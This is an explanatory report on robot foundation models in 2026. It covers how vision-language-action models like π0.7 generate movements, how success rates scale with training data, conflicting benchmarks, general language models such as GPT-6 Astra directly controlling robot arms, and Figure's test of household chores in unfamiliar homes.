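A robot foundation model combines many of the better methods now available to robot makers. It is one large neural network trained on many robots and tasks so that others can reuse it for new ones. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), until about 2021 researchers mainly used existing language and vision models to recognise objects and interpret requests, while hand-engineered controllers still determined how the robot moved. Since then, researchers have built vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also produce the movements.

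With a good enough VLA, a company could avoid much of the programming that made older robots expensive to use, and give a robot a new job just by telling it what to do.

### From camera image to movement

The American start-up Physical Intelligence presented its VLA π0.7 in April 2026. The technical report, *π0.7* by Ai, Amin and colleagues, is detailed enough to show how such a model works.

A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained to connect pictures with words, mostly using material from the internet. π0.7 uses Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The network receives images from up to four cameras, including a few from the preceding seconds, along with the robot's joint angles and a written instruction such as "open the fridge door". It converts these inputs into numbers that represent the scene and the request.

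A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", takes those numbers as input and produces an action chunk, a list of the next 50 commands for the arms. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second of movement. A simple controller of the older kind then drives the motors to each position in turn. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk based on newer images, so it corrects its course two or three times a second. Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one high-end chip, and the arms keep moving in the meantime.

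### Imitation and flow matching

Most of what a VLA learns about movement comes from teleoperation. Each recording pairs camera images with the operator's next movement, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make that movement as probable as possible given the images and the instruction.

Predicting the average movement would be the obvious way to do this, but it can go badly wrong. If half the operators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into the cup. Many VLAs avoid this with a method called flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random numbers into a plausible movement. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, set out the formula for LingBot-VLA, a model from the Chinese company Robbyant. Let A be the chunk that the operator recorded, ε a chunk of random numbers, and s a number between 0 and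 1. Training mixes the two:

Aₛ = s × A + (1 − s) × ε

The network v receives the mixture Aₛ, the value of s and the observation O (the images, instruction and joint angles). It has to estimate the direction from the random numbers to the real movement, which is A − ε. Training makes the squared error as small as possible on average:

loss = average of ‖v(Aₛ, O, s) − (A − ε)‖²

If the recorded value for one joint is 0.8 and the random number is −0.2, then at s = 0.5 the mixture is 0.3 and the correct answer is 1.0, the recorded value minus the random number. When the robot is working, there is no recording to aim at, so the action expert starts from random numbers, estimates the direction, moves a fifth of the way and estimates again. With perfect estimates, five steps of 0.2 would lead from −0.2 to 0.8. For the cup, the first estimate may point somewhere between the two routes, but as the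 numbers get closer to one route, later estimates move them the rest of the way to it. A different random start can produce the other route.

A model that only imitates people will pick up their slowness and their mistakes. Physical Intelligence had partly addressed this by having versions of an earlier model, π0.6, each practise a single task by trial and error. π0.7 learned from recordings of these specialists as well as from people. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the general model roughly matches the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and completes more of the difficult laundry and more boxes per hour than they do.

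### What π0.7 adds

The company's earlier models, π0, π0.5 and π0.6, learned from recordings that were each paired with a short description of the task. That works when all the recordings are good, but if careful and clumsy attempts have the same description, the network learns to do something in between. π0.7 gets much more information about each recording.

Part of it is more detailed language. Besides "clean the kitchen", the model receives the current step, such as "open the fridge door". It also receives notes on how long the attempt took, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. These notes let the engineers train on failures they would otherwise have thrown away. When the robot is working, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes, at a speed that only the fastest 15% of the recordings reached.

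Ai and colleagues used laundry folding to test the value of the notes. They sorted recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without the notes. Models trained with the notes kept improving as the data grew, even though the average recording got worse, while extra data could make models trained without the notes worse. This matters a good deal because the field is short of data and mediocre recordings are much easier to get than excellent ones.

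The last addition is a picture of the goal, generated by a separate model with 14 billion parameters. It shows what the cameras should see a few seconds later, for example the gripper already on the door handle. A picture can specify a grasp that would be tedious to describe in words. The image model also carries over knowledge from the web about what things normally look like. In the team's own recordings, food went only from the fridge to the microwave. When they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the generated pictures were critical to its success.

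### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

In the most impressive result, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are industrial arms longer and much heavier than the ones Physical Intelligence mostly uses. The company had recorded plenty of shirt folding on a small two-armed robot but none on the UR5e. Operators of the small robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

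For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice. They knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. The shirt started flat on the table. To succeed, an operator had to make three folds, each aligned to within five inches, and earn full marks for the final result.

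The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 with generated goal pictures succeeded 80% of the time. On a measure that gives credit for partial progress, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%. (A success rate of 80.6% isn't possible with 30 attempts, so the team may have counted or averaged differently.) The test is too small to rank scores this close. With 24 successes in 30 attempts, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

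The result also doesn't mean that the robot folds shirts as well as a person does, because the people were steering an awkward machine remotely on their first few tries and would probably have improved by the end of the day. It does support the idea that a skill can move from a cheap robot that is easy to steer to a strong one that is harder to steer. If that holds for other tasks, companies would not have to record everything again for each new machine.

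### The air fryer

A different test, with kitchen appliances, was whether π0.7 could combine what it had learned to do a task that nobody had demonstrated. It managed some short tasks that the company had no recordings of, including pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones.

Longer tasks were too difficult for the robot. Ai and colleagues write that simply asking it to cook a sweet potato "would not work", because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. Physical Intelligence's blog post on the model, *π0.7* (2026), describes an attempt to load the air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but never finished. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel.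 The engineers then trained another network on the coaches' instructions so that it could coach the robot, which performed about as well as it had with a live coach. Talking to a robot is far easier than steering its arms, so this may turn out to be the paper's most useful finding.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but it succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

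It is also uncertain how new the tasks were to the model. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some from DROID, a public dataset. The company thinks these look quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip an arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task with a different object. Ai and colleagues concede that with such a large dataset they can't be sure what is truly unseen, but they argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces and that the practical benefit is much the same either way.

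That reply is fair if the goal is to cook a sweet potato, but it is less satisfying for a forecast. If the model can handle only tasks close to its recordings, each new kind of work will need new recordings, and robots will spread only as fast as people can make those recordings. If it recombines skills freely, progress could be much faster. The air fryer test doesn't show which of these is true.

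Firms that use these models still normally record new demonstrations for their own tasks. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began to let other firms adapt its models over the internet. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine in which a firm collects demonstrations, trains the model on them, tests it on the robot, and uses the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one early user, Almond, had a robot removing rough edges from metal parts. The company concedes in the announcement that "real-world robotic applications are not easy". Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, though it had no revenue yet. The company ran all the π0.7 tests itself and has a lot to gain from good results.

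### The shortage of robot data

The internet has little data that robots can learn from directly, so robot companies have to produce almost all of their own. Teleoperation is slow and expensive and requires a robot for every operator. The recordings also tend to repeat the same few tasks in the same few rooms. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) argues that objects, rooms, robots, goals and ways of touching things can combine in so many ways that even a huge dataset will include only a scattered few of the combinations.

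The largest datasets contain fewer hours than one might expect, though. LingBot-VLA learned from about 20,000 hours of teleoperation on nine types of two-armed robot, which is ten years of full-time work for one person or a month or so for a team of 100. If the 13,000 Chinese humanoids that may have gone to data centres for training each recorded four useful hours a day, they would produce that amount in less than half a day. The number of hours therefore seems unlikely to remain the main obstacle for long. Varied data is harder to get. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data, its performance on new short tasks dropped substantially, while removing a random fifth did much less harm.

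One way to get more varied demonstrations is to record them without a robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, most of them made by people using handheld grippers fitted with cameras. People can use these grippers in homes, shops, factories or outdoors, and the recordings still show how a gripper has to move. An AI model wrote descriptions of all the recordings in about two weeks. Xiaomi then trained the robot model on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from real robots, to adapt it to their bodies and to the way people phrase requests.

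Other developers use first-person video of people doing ordinary tasks. Dyna Robotics (2026), an American company, advertises a model trained on over a million hours of it. Such video is cheap and varied, but it shows hands instead of grippers and does not record force.

### What more data has bought

LingBot-VLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 both improved steadily as their developers added data, though the tests were narrow. Wu and colleagues trained versions of LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data and tested them on 25 tasks with real robots. Success rates rose throughout that range and had not levelled off at 20,000 hours. The general pattern was the same on three types of robot.

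Xiaomi's experiment is more informative because the robots worked in places they had never been. The four tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The model had been trained on these tasks, but with other objects in other rooms. Without any of the handheld recordings, it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding about 2,500 hours of recordings raised this to 53%, and 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. The last doubling added six percentage points, so the gains were shrinking but had not stopped.

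The controlled comparison ends at 20,000 hours because Xiaomi lacked the computing power to repeat it with more. It therefore doesn't show how success changes between 20,000 hours and the headline figure of 100,000. If each further doubling also added six points, the full dataset would bring success to about 89%, but that is an extrapolation.

In some other results, success rises by a fixed amount each time the data grows by a fixed factor. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) writes this as success = a + b × log₁₀(hours) and tests it in simulation with first-person video. In one set-up, success in unfamiliar scenes was 29.2% without any video, 49.1% with 100 hours and 73.2% with 50,000 hours, a gain of about nine points for every tenfold increase in video. At that rate, reaching 90% would take about four million hours, nearly 80 times the largest amount tested. That much video is conceivable, since one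 company already claims a million hours, but a business would want a success rate well above 90% from a machine working alone. In scenes like those in its training data, the model gained little from additional video.

More data doesn't always help. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), developers trained a robot's model on different amounts of human video, then had the robot attempt three tasks 20 times each. When they labelled the video with hand positions, average success rose from 58% with 1,000 hours to 75% with 3,000, then fell to 55% with 5,000, the same as with no video. With another labelling method, it rose from 63% to 80% to 85% over the same amounts. Results on single tasks varied a lot, so some of the drop may be chance. Even so, how developers label the video seems to matter at least as much as how much they have. *UniWAM* (2026) finds that human video starts to help only at about 1,000 hours.

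*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) measures how robots' performance on unseen tasks changes with the amount of training data, over the widest range of any controlled study, from 300 to 30,000 hours. Average performance was still improving at 30,000 hours, although some skills got worse along the way. The study did not hold computation constant, so part of the improvement may come from longer training.

A trained model can already learn a new job from a few hours of demonstrations. Xiaomi gave its model 36 hours of demonstrations in total for packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing a box. The model then succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5 after the same training. An average of nine hours of demonstrations per task costs much less than a custom programming project, but a robot that fails a quarter of its attempts isn't reliable enough to replace a worker.

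### The case against relying on data

Some prominent researchers think the whole approach is mistaken. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, calls the idea that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed. It also reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argues that methods that succeeded for language do not work for robots. The steady curves count against the strongest version of this view because they show that more data improves these models, but they do not show whether it can ever make the models reliable.

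*The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes breadth, the range of places and objects a robot can handle, from depth, its precision at a particular task, and describes the two as largely independent. Earlier work found that adding new places and objects improves breadth far more than repeating demonstrations in the same setting. A company could therefore collect recordings from a million kitchens and still have a robot that can't reliably fit a plug into a socket.

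*Beyond Data Scaling* argues more moderately that data matters but that most training wastes it. A vision-language model already represents objects and spatial relations well, and training it on a narrow set of robot recordings can overwrite that knowledge. The paper's model, VLAct, keeps the vision part and the lower half of the language part fixed while it learns from robot recordings. It also continues to train on describing pictures, and uses three different action experts at once so that its knowledge doesn't become tied to any one of them.

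VLAct, which used only public data and 16 graphics processors, succeeded in 92.5% of short single-arm tasks on real robot arms, compared with 77.5% for a model built on the same vision-language network. On two-arm tasks, the success rates were 72% and 44%. But the comparison model had no robot training before it learned the test tasks, so these gaps include the benefit of VLAct's robot data. The developers separately measured the effect of keeping part of the network fixed, which was under four points. Starting from a better language model can also help. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), a much larger language model nearly doubled success when the robot had only five demonstrations per task.

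A company can combine better representations with more data. On a simulated test called RoboDojo, Xiaomi's model succeeded about twice as often as VLAct (13.9% against 7.6%). The two models differ in many ways besides data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it gives no reason to think that clever training has made large datasets unnecessary.

### Tests that disagree

Another problem is that nobody has a good common measure of how capable these models are. LingBot-VLA succeeds in 89% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, a popular simulated test, but in 3% on RoboDojo.

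| Model | RoboTwin 2.0 (simulated, uncluttered scenes) | GM-100 (100 tasks on real robots) | RoboDojo (simulated, 42 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 88.6% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 13.0% | 6.9% |
| VLAct | 92.5% | – | 7.6% |
| Fast-WAM | 91.9% | – | 2.0% |

These are the shares of attempts that succeeded completely, as reported by Wu and colleagues and *Beyond Data Scaling*. For RoboTwin, the models first train on thousands of demonstrations from the same simulator, so a high score mostly shows that they have learned that simulator well. An older test, LIBERO, is now so easy that *Beyond Data Scaling* calls it saturated. LingBot-VLA beats π0.5 on two of the three tests and loses on the other.

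The GM-100 result is probably the most sobering. Each model trained on 130 good demonstrations of every task, recorded on the same robots used in the test. The robots stood at a table and had three minutes for each attempt. The best model still finished only about one attempt in six, although on average it got 35% of the way through. On one type of robot, LingBot-VLA succeeded every time at one task and never at dozens of others.

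The GM-100 results date from early 2026, and models have improved since. By 24 August the leading model on RoboDojo, DM0.5, had reached 19%, nearly three times the score of π0.5. The top 20 there does not include π0.7, whose best-known results come from tasks, robots and scoring rules that its developers chose. π0.7 may well be far ahead of the models in the table, but no common test shows by how much.

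## Language models put in control of robots

VLAs learn movement from recordings of robots, and these recordings are scarce. One way around the shortage is to let a general-purpose language model operate the robot itself. If that works, every improvement in chatbots also improves robots, and the lack of robot data matters much less. Otherwise, robotics could stay years behind software, however capable the software becomes.

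### Anthropic's experiments

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a broad test of this idea in which 12 language models from several companies controlled a range of machines. The simplest, all simulated, were a pendulum to balance upright, a hopping robot and a pair of pinball flippers. The others were a robot arm with seven joints, a four-legged robot with 12 (the Unitree Go2) and a humanoid with 29 (the Unitree G1). Most of the work was in simulation, but the team also had a real Go2.

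The models controlled these bodies in four ways. Under direct control, a model chose a force or a small movement, observed the result and chose the next. Under code control, it wrote a Python program that ran the robot without further help. It could also train a policy, a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movements, by designing a reward and letting the network learn by trial and error in simulation. Or it could steer a policy that someone else had trained by sending commands such as a walking speed, while the policy controlled the joints.

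Anthropic's composite score, which averages most of the tasks on a common scale, ranges from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is not meaningful on its own, but newer Claude models generally scored higher. On the toys, newer models were barely better than older models at the first attempt but improved much more after failing.

The models did badly when they controlled the arm directly. The 40 simulated tasks, which included putting a plate on a stove, came from LIBERO, which is now easy for VLAs. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Mythos Preview, completing about 11 of 200 attempts. The models seem to have failed partly because they had difficulty locating objects. When Berman and colleagues added a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was, Mythos Preview's success rate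 rose from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks.

Legged robots were harder to control. Several models wrote programs that kept the simulated Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which the team considered long enough to show stable balance. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether by direct control, by code or by training a policy for four hours.

Every language model did far better when a pretrained policy handled the joints than it had alone. The policy, a VLA called MolmoAct, proposed movements that the model could accept, change or replace. But every pairing did worse than MolmoAct unsupervised, and Mythos Preview reduced MolmoAct's performance more than some older models did because it overrode good proposals too often. Supervision was more useful on three new tasks, where MolmoAct never succeeded alone but completed a fair number of attempts with Mythos Preview supervising.

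The best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks for the simulated Go2 when it used a pretrained walking policy. In Anthropic's office, no model could drive the real robot one lap around the hallways. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped it.

### Too slow to balance

Keeping a legged robot upright requires about 83 decisions a second. Language models that answer without extended reasoning take 2.5 to 5 seconds to make one. That is 200 to 400 times too slow, and a real robot would fall before the first correction arrived.

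Berman and colleagues removed this problem by pausing the simulator while the model worked. Their balancing and walking results therefore show what the models could do if they were much faster. If the speed of models doubled every year, they would need eight or nine years to catch up. That estimate is optimistic, because the strongest models often reason at length before they answer. The team did not pause the simulator for the arm, but an arm bolted to a table can safely stay still while the model works, so slowness probably explains little of the 5.5%.

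### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a general-purpose model that leads in computer use, software engineering, science and professional work. In September and October 2026, several teams connected this model to robots, and it did much better than the models in Anthropic's study.

The robot maker Galbot tested GPT-6 Astra on ten simulated tasks for a single arm, mostly picking up the right object and putting it in the right place. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts by direct control. The VLA π0.5, which had been trained to control robots but not on these tasks, succeeded in 18. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) chose five difficult tasks from a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, and Astra succeeded 64% of the time without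 seeing a demonstration. The tasks and tools differ from Anthropic's, so the gap between 5.5% and 64% does not measure progress exactly, but it is too large to come only from the set-up.

On RoboDojo, where the best VLA had reached 19% by late August, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares several ways of using the model:

| What controls the simulated robot | Success on RoboDojo |
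|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra checking the movements π0.5 proposes | 25.8% |
| Astra with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra with notes, checking π0.5 | 54.2% |

Astra analyzed the demonstrations that VLAs normally train on, then made the notes by writing itself instructions and small programs. Its parameters did not change. A version of the full combination scored 49% on the public leaderboard, more than twice the August record. With its notes and ten times the usual number of steps, Astra reached 82%, mostly because it could detect a failed grasp and try again.

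That is a remarkable score for a model that OpenAI did not build to control robots, but it depends on the robot's surroundings staying the same while the model computes. An attempt with the longer limit took more than three hours on average. Even within the normal limit, the model computed for an average of 55 minutes, while the robot moved for between 8 and 76 seconds. In a simulated kitchen where time kept passing as the model computed, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner was not off until about 90 seconds later, and the egg had charred by then.

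### Where Astra still fails

The same researchers connected Astra to eight real robots without giving it any demonstrations. It was reliable at the easiest kind of task, picking up and placing rigid objects, which it did in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one of the arms and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. It could make a humanoid turn, walk to a target and stop, because the manufacturer's own controller moved the legs. The humanoid also picked up objects in two of three trials, but one trial took over an hour, and Astra spent about 90% of the time deliberating. Extra attempts also carry risks on a real machine, since motors overheat and a hard contact can trigger an emergency stop.

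Astra also did some things that nobody had shown it. When it was putting a flower in a vase, the camera on the arm holding the stem did not show the opening, so Astra moved its other arm until that arm's camera did, and then inserted the flower. Human operators rarely do this when they record demonstrations because they can look directly at the vase, so a VLA has little chance to learn it from them.

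The failures are mostly in movements that are hard to put into words. Zhou and colleagues built simulated tasks that were easy to understand but required the arm to turn and move at the same time along a tight path, and Astra succeeded in 11% of them. On real robots it succeeded 40% of the time overall. In another of their experiments, on simulated tasks involving contact, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone, 30% when it also received images from touch sensors, and 50% when it received the same forces as numbers in text. Rus's point about force therefore applies to language models too, although part of the difficulty seems to be that they use information about forces better as text than as images.

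Galbot found that Astra was most limited in controlling hands and legs. In one test, a simulated hand had to keep turning a cylinder at a steady rate. Small networks trained only for this task kept the cylinder at the right angle 77% of the time, while Astra did so 0.5% of the time. With a different object, Astra never lost its grip but turned the object too slowly, apparently because it did not release individual fingers to reposition them.

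To make a simulated humanoid walk, Astra had to write out 1,625 consistent numbers for each half-second of motion. It failed to cross the obstacle course in all five attempts, while a specialised network crossed it in 13 seconds. Astra's last attempt used 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, so 30 seconds of walking took nearly three hours to compute. The specialised network planned each stretch of motion in about 0.08 seconds.

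### Using a large language model without the wait

Galbot and three Chinese universities tried a different way of using a large model in *ScaleVLA*, published in November 2026. They built VLAs on six language models of between 2 and 552 billion parameters. They kept each language model fixed and trained only the part that produces movements, using the same design, demonstrations and training budget each time. The largest VLA, also called ScaleVLA, uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

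All of these VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time on ordinary LIBERO, which makes them hard to compare. The researchers therefore used LIBERO-PRO, which is also simulated but changes the objects or the surroundings after training, so a VLA that has only memorised the original scenes fails. ScaleVLA succeeded in 45.1% of attempts, compared with at most 31.3% for the others. The knowledge in a large language model seems to help a robot cope with change, although ScaleVLA still failed in more than half of its attempts.

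The result is weaker evidence than it seems that larger models succeed more often. Among the smaller models, success did not rise steadily with size. The model with 8 billion parameters scored 31.3%, while the two with 32 billion scored 22.8% and 30.1%. The 552-billion-parameter model comes from a different family and, in at least one of the tests, received more than twice as much input for each observation. Its advantage could come from better training or a more detailed view as well as from its size.

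ScaleVLA largely avoids the speed problem. It takes 216 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, compared with about 115 for the smallest models. That is fast enough to control an arm but still too slow to keep a robot balanced. ScaleVLA is this fast because it does not reason in words and runs only the first half of its language model, once per chunk, with only a fraction of the parameters active. However, it needs four high-end chips instead of one.

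The researchers also trained a real two-armed robot to plug in a phone charger. ScaleVLA succeeded in nine of ten trials and the version with a 2-billion-parameter model in four. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time. A third version succeeded in eight. It used the language model from π0.5, which is much smaller than ScaleVLA's but had already been trained on a lot of robot data. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket, ScaleVLA succeeded in eight of 15 trials, the 2-billion-parameter version in five and the π0.5 version in seven. These trials are too few to show whether ScaleVLA or the π0.5 version is better, so a lot of robot data may help about as much as a very large language model.

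### General intelligence or separate skill?

This evidence could mean that general intelligence will soon supply the skill that robots lack, as expected by people who think artificial general intelligence would bring capable robots. It could also mean that language models supply planning and recognition, while control of contact and balance needs its own data.

The speed of improvement favours the first reading. Within a few months, direct control of an arm went from almost never working to working most of the time on simple tasks, apparently without much robot data in the model's training. Astra can also recover from mistakes and find a better view, which is hard to describe as mere planning. Anyone who concluded from the July results that language models can't operate robot arms would have been wrong by September.

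The pattern of failures favours the second. Astra is excellent at choosing and placing objects but poor at inserting, rotating and walking, and far smaller specialised networks do much better at rotating and walking. When Astra worked with π0.5 on ten RoboDojo tasks in Galbot's tests, success rose from 26% to 48%, and π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements. General scores don't predict robot skill very well. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 18 manipulation tasks and found that some with similar averages on public benchmarks differed widely in how they performed and improved.

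The second reading describes the robots of 2026 better, but people may not have to demonstrate every skill. In *ScaleVLA*, ten demonstrations per task with the largest language model gave slightly better results than 50 with a small one (87.8% against 85.6% on one set of simulated tasks), so stronger language models can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Language models may also learn to produce the missing controllers. The models in Anthropic's study could already train simple policies in simulation, and newer Claude models were better at it, although none trained a humanoid to stand up. A model that could train controllers reliably would not need to make 83 decisions a second, because the small network it trained would make them.

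Progress in chatbots therefore carries over to robots, but unevenly. It seems likely to help first with jobs that consist of recognising, choosing and placing rigid objects, where a pause does no harm, such as sorting parcels rather than lifting patients. How soon robots can do work that requires touch or balance still depends on how quickly companies can collect robot data or generate it in simulation, though better chatbots shorten the wait.

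## Household robots: dexterity, reliability and safety

Housework combines most of what is still difficult for robots. A household robot has to handle soft and fragile objects, keep its balance in rooms that nobody arranged for it, and work close to people. In September 2026 the humanoid maker Figure published an unusually large test of whether a robot can do chores in homes it has never entered.

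### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 robots, controlled by the Helix 2.5 model, tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds there. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, calls the ability to work in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics. The earlier Helix 02 model could do long jobs such as unloading a dishwasher, but Figure had to record training data in the places where the robot would work.

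Helix 2.5 learned first from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). That is about 50,000 hours a day, or two and a half times all the teleoperation data used to train LingBot-VLA. Figure then trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places. The test was therefore "zero-shot" only for the homes and the objects, because the robot had already been trained on the chores themselves, such as making beds.

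Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (roughly, "Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that did chores in 30 homes it had never seen"), reports that Figure set aside toys, towels and bedding for the test. An AI model and then people checked that none of these items appeared in the training data for the chores. The test used the beds and sofas already in the homes. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, crumpled the towels or messed up the bed.

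A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore and no one had to step in for safety. Depending on the chore, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or pull two pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top of the bed and spread the duvet flat. It had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

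Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and the same training for the chores but had never learned from Index:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

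Figure reports 9% for the model without Index, although the counts work out to 8.3%. The difference is minor beside the rise to 56%. ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) ("Figure sends a robot into strangers' homes empty-handed for the first time") reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site, with half as much data for adapting it to the chores. It also describes the evaluation as blind, which presumably means the staff judging a trial did not know which model was running.

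### What the test leaves out

Figure chose the chores, the homes and the scoring rules, and no outside group has repeated the test. The comparison probably also overstates the benefit of Index, because the model without it started from random weights and saw only the training data for the chores. Most developers would start from a vision-language model, as Figure did with Helix 02. The experiment shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual kind.

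Rented homes may be easier than lived-in ones. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) ("Figure AI says it has found a scaling law for robots, but rivals say it can't generalise at all") says the homes in the video still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) ("Figure's new model does chores in 30 unfamiliar homes") reports that in one demonstration a person handed the robot the basket, and folding four towels took more than five minutes. The same video shows the robot missing an object, changing its angle and trying again, a useful skill in a messy room.

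The success rates also count all failures equally, whether the robot left a toy under the sofa or someone had to stop it before it hurt them. For a family deciding whether to leave the robot alone with a toddler, the kind of failure matters more than the average success rate.

Two competitors were quick to criticise the results. Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, told his followers that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed to the 183 failures. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, went further. He argued that a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time, and concluded from Figure's numbers that learning by imitation can't generalise. That definition seems too strict. A model that goes from 8% to 56% in homes it has never seen has clearly learned something transferable, even if it isn't yet reliable.

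Sunday reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), compared with Figure's 62% success rate. GeekPark points out that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because each of Figure's trials required folding four towels. At its reported rate, Sunday's robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time (0.991⁴). Part of the remaining gap may be because Figure tested its robot in unfamiliar homes, or because the robot also had to put the towels in the basket.

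### How reliable is reliable enough?

Suppose a household robot attempts ten chores a day, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of finishing all ten is p¹⁰, and the expected number of failures in a week is 70 × (1 − p).

| Success per chore | Chance of ten in a row | Failures per week | Chance of a week without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.3% | 31 | practically none |
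| 95% | 60% | 3.5 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.07 (one in 14 weeks) | 93% |

At a 56% success rate, the family would have about one day a year without a failure. At 95%, they would still have to fix a failure every other day, which may be acceptable when the robot is handling towels but not a pan of hot oil. Real failures would also cluster. A robot that can't manage a particular duvet would fail with it every morning, while the neighbours' robot might have no trouble.

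Trying again could help a lot. If the robot always noticed its failures and each attempt were independent, a 56% chance of success per attempt would rise to 81% with up to two attempts and 96% with up to four. But the robot might fail again for the same reason, and some failures, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

A single chore also contains many movements. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right would still make 100 mistakes a day. If a chore takes 100 movements and any mistake ruins it, each movement has to succeed 99.999% of the time for the chore to succeed 99.9% of the time. Robots that can recover from mistakes don't need to be nearly that precise, so recovery may improve reliability more than perfect movements would.

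Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, asks whether Figure can reach 95% within a few months. Figure has some grounds for optimism. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the one before, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling. It also forecast the error for the largest amount almost exactly from the results for the three smaller ones. However, Figure was forecasting prediction error rather than finished chores, and small errors can add up over five minutes of folding.

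Progress is better measured by failures. Raising the success rate from 56% to 95% means cutting failures about ninefold, and reaching 99.9% means cutting them another fiftyfold. Nobody has measured how quickly failures are falling in housework, but if they halved every year, robots would reach 99.9% on these chores in about nine years, or around 2035. If each halving took two years, they would get there in about 2044, after the period considered here.

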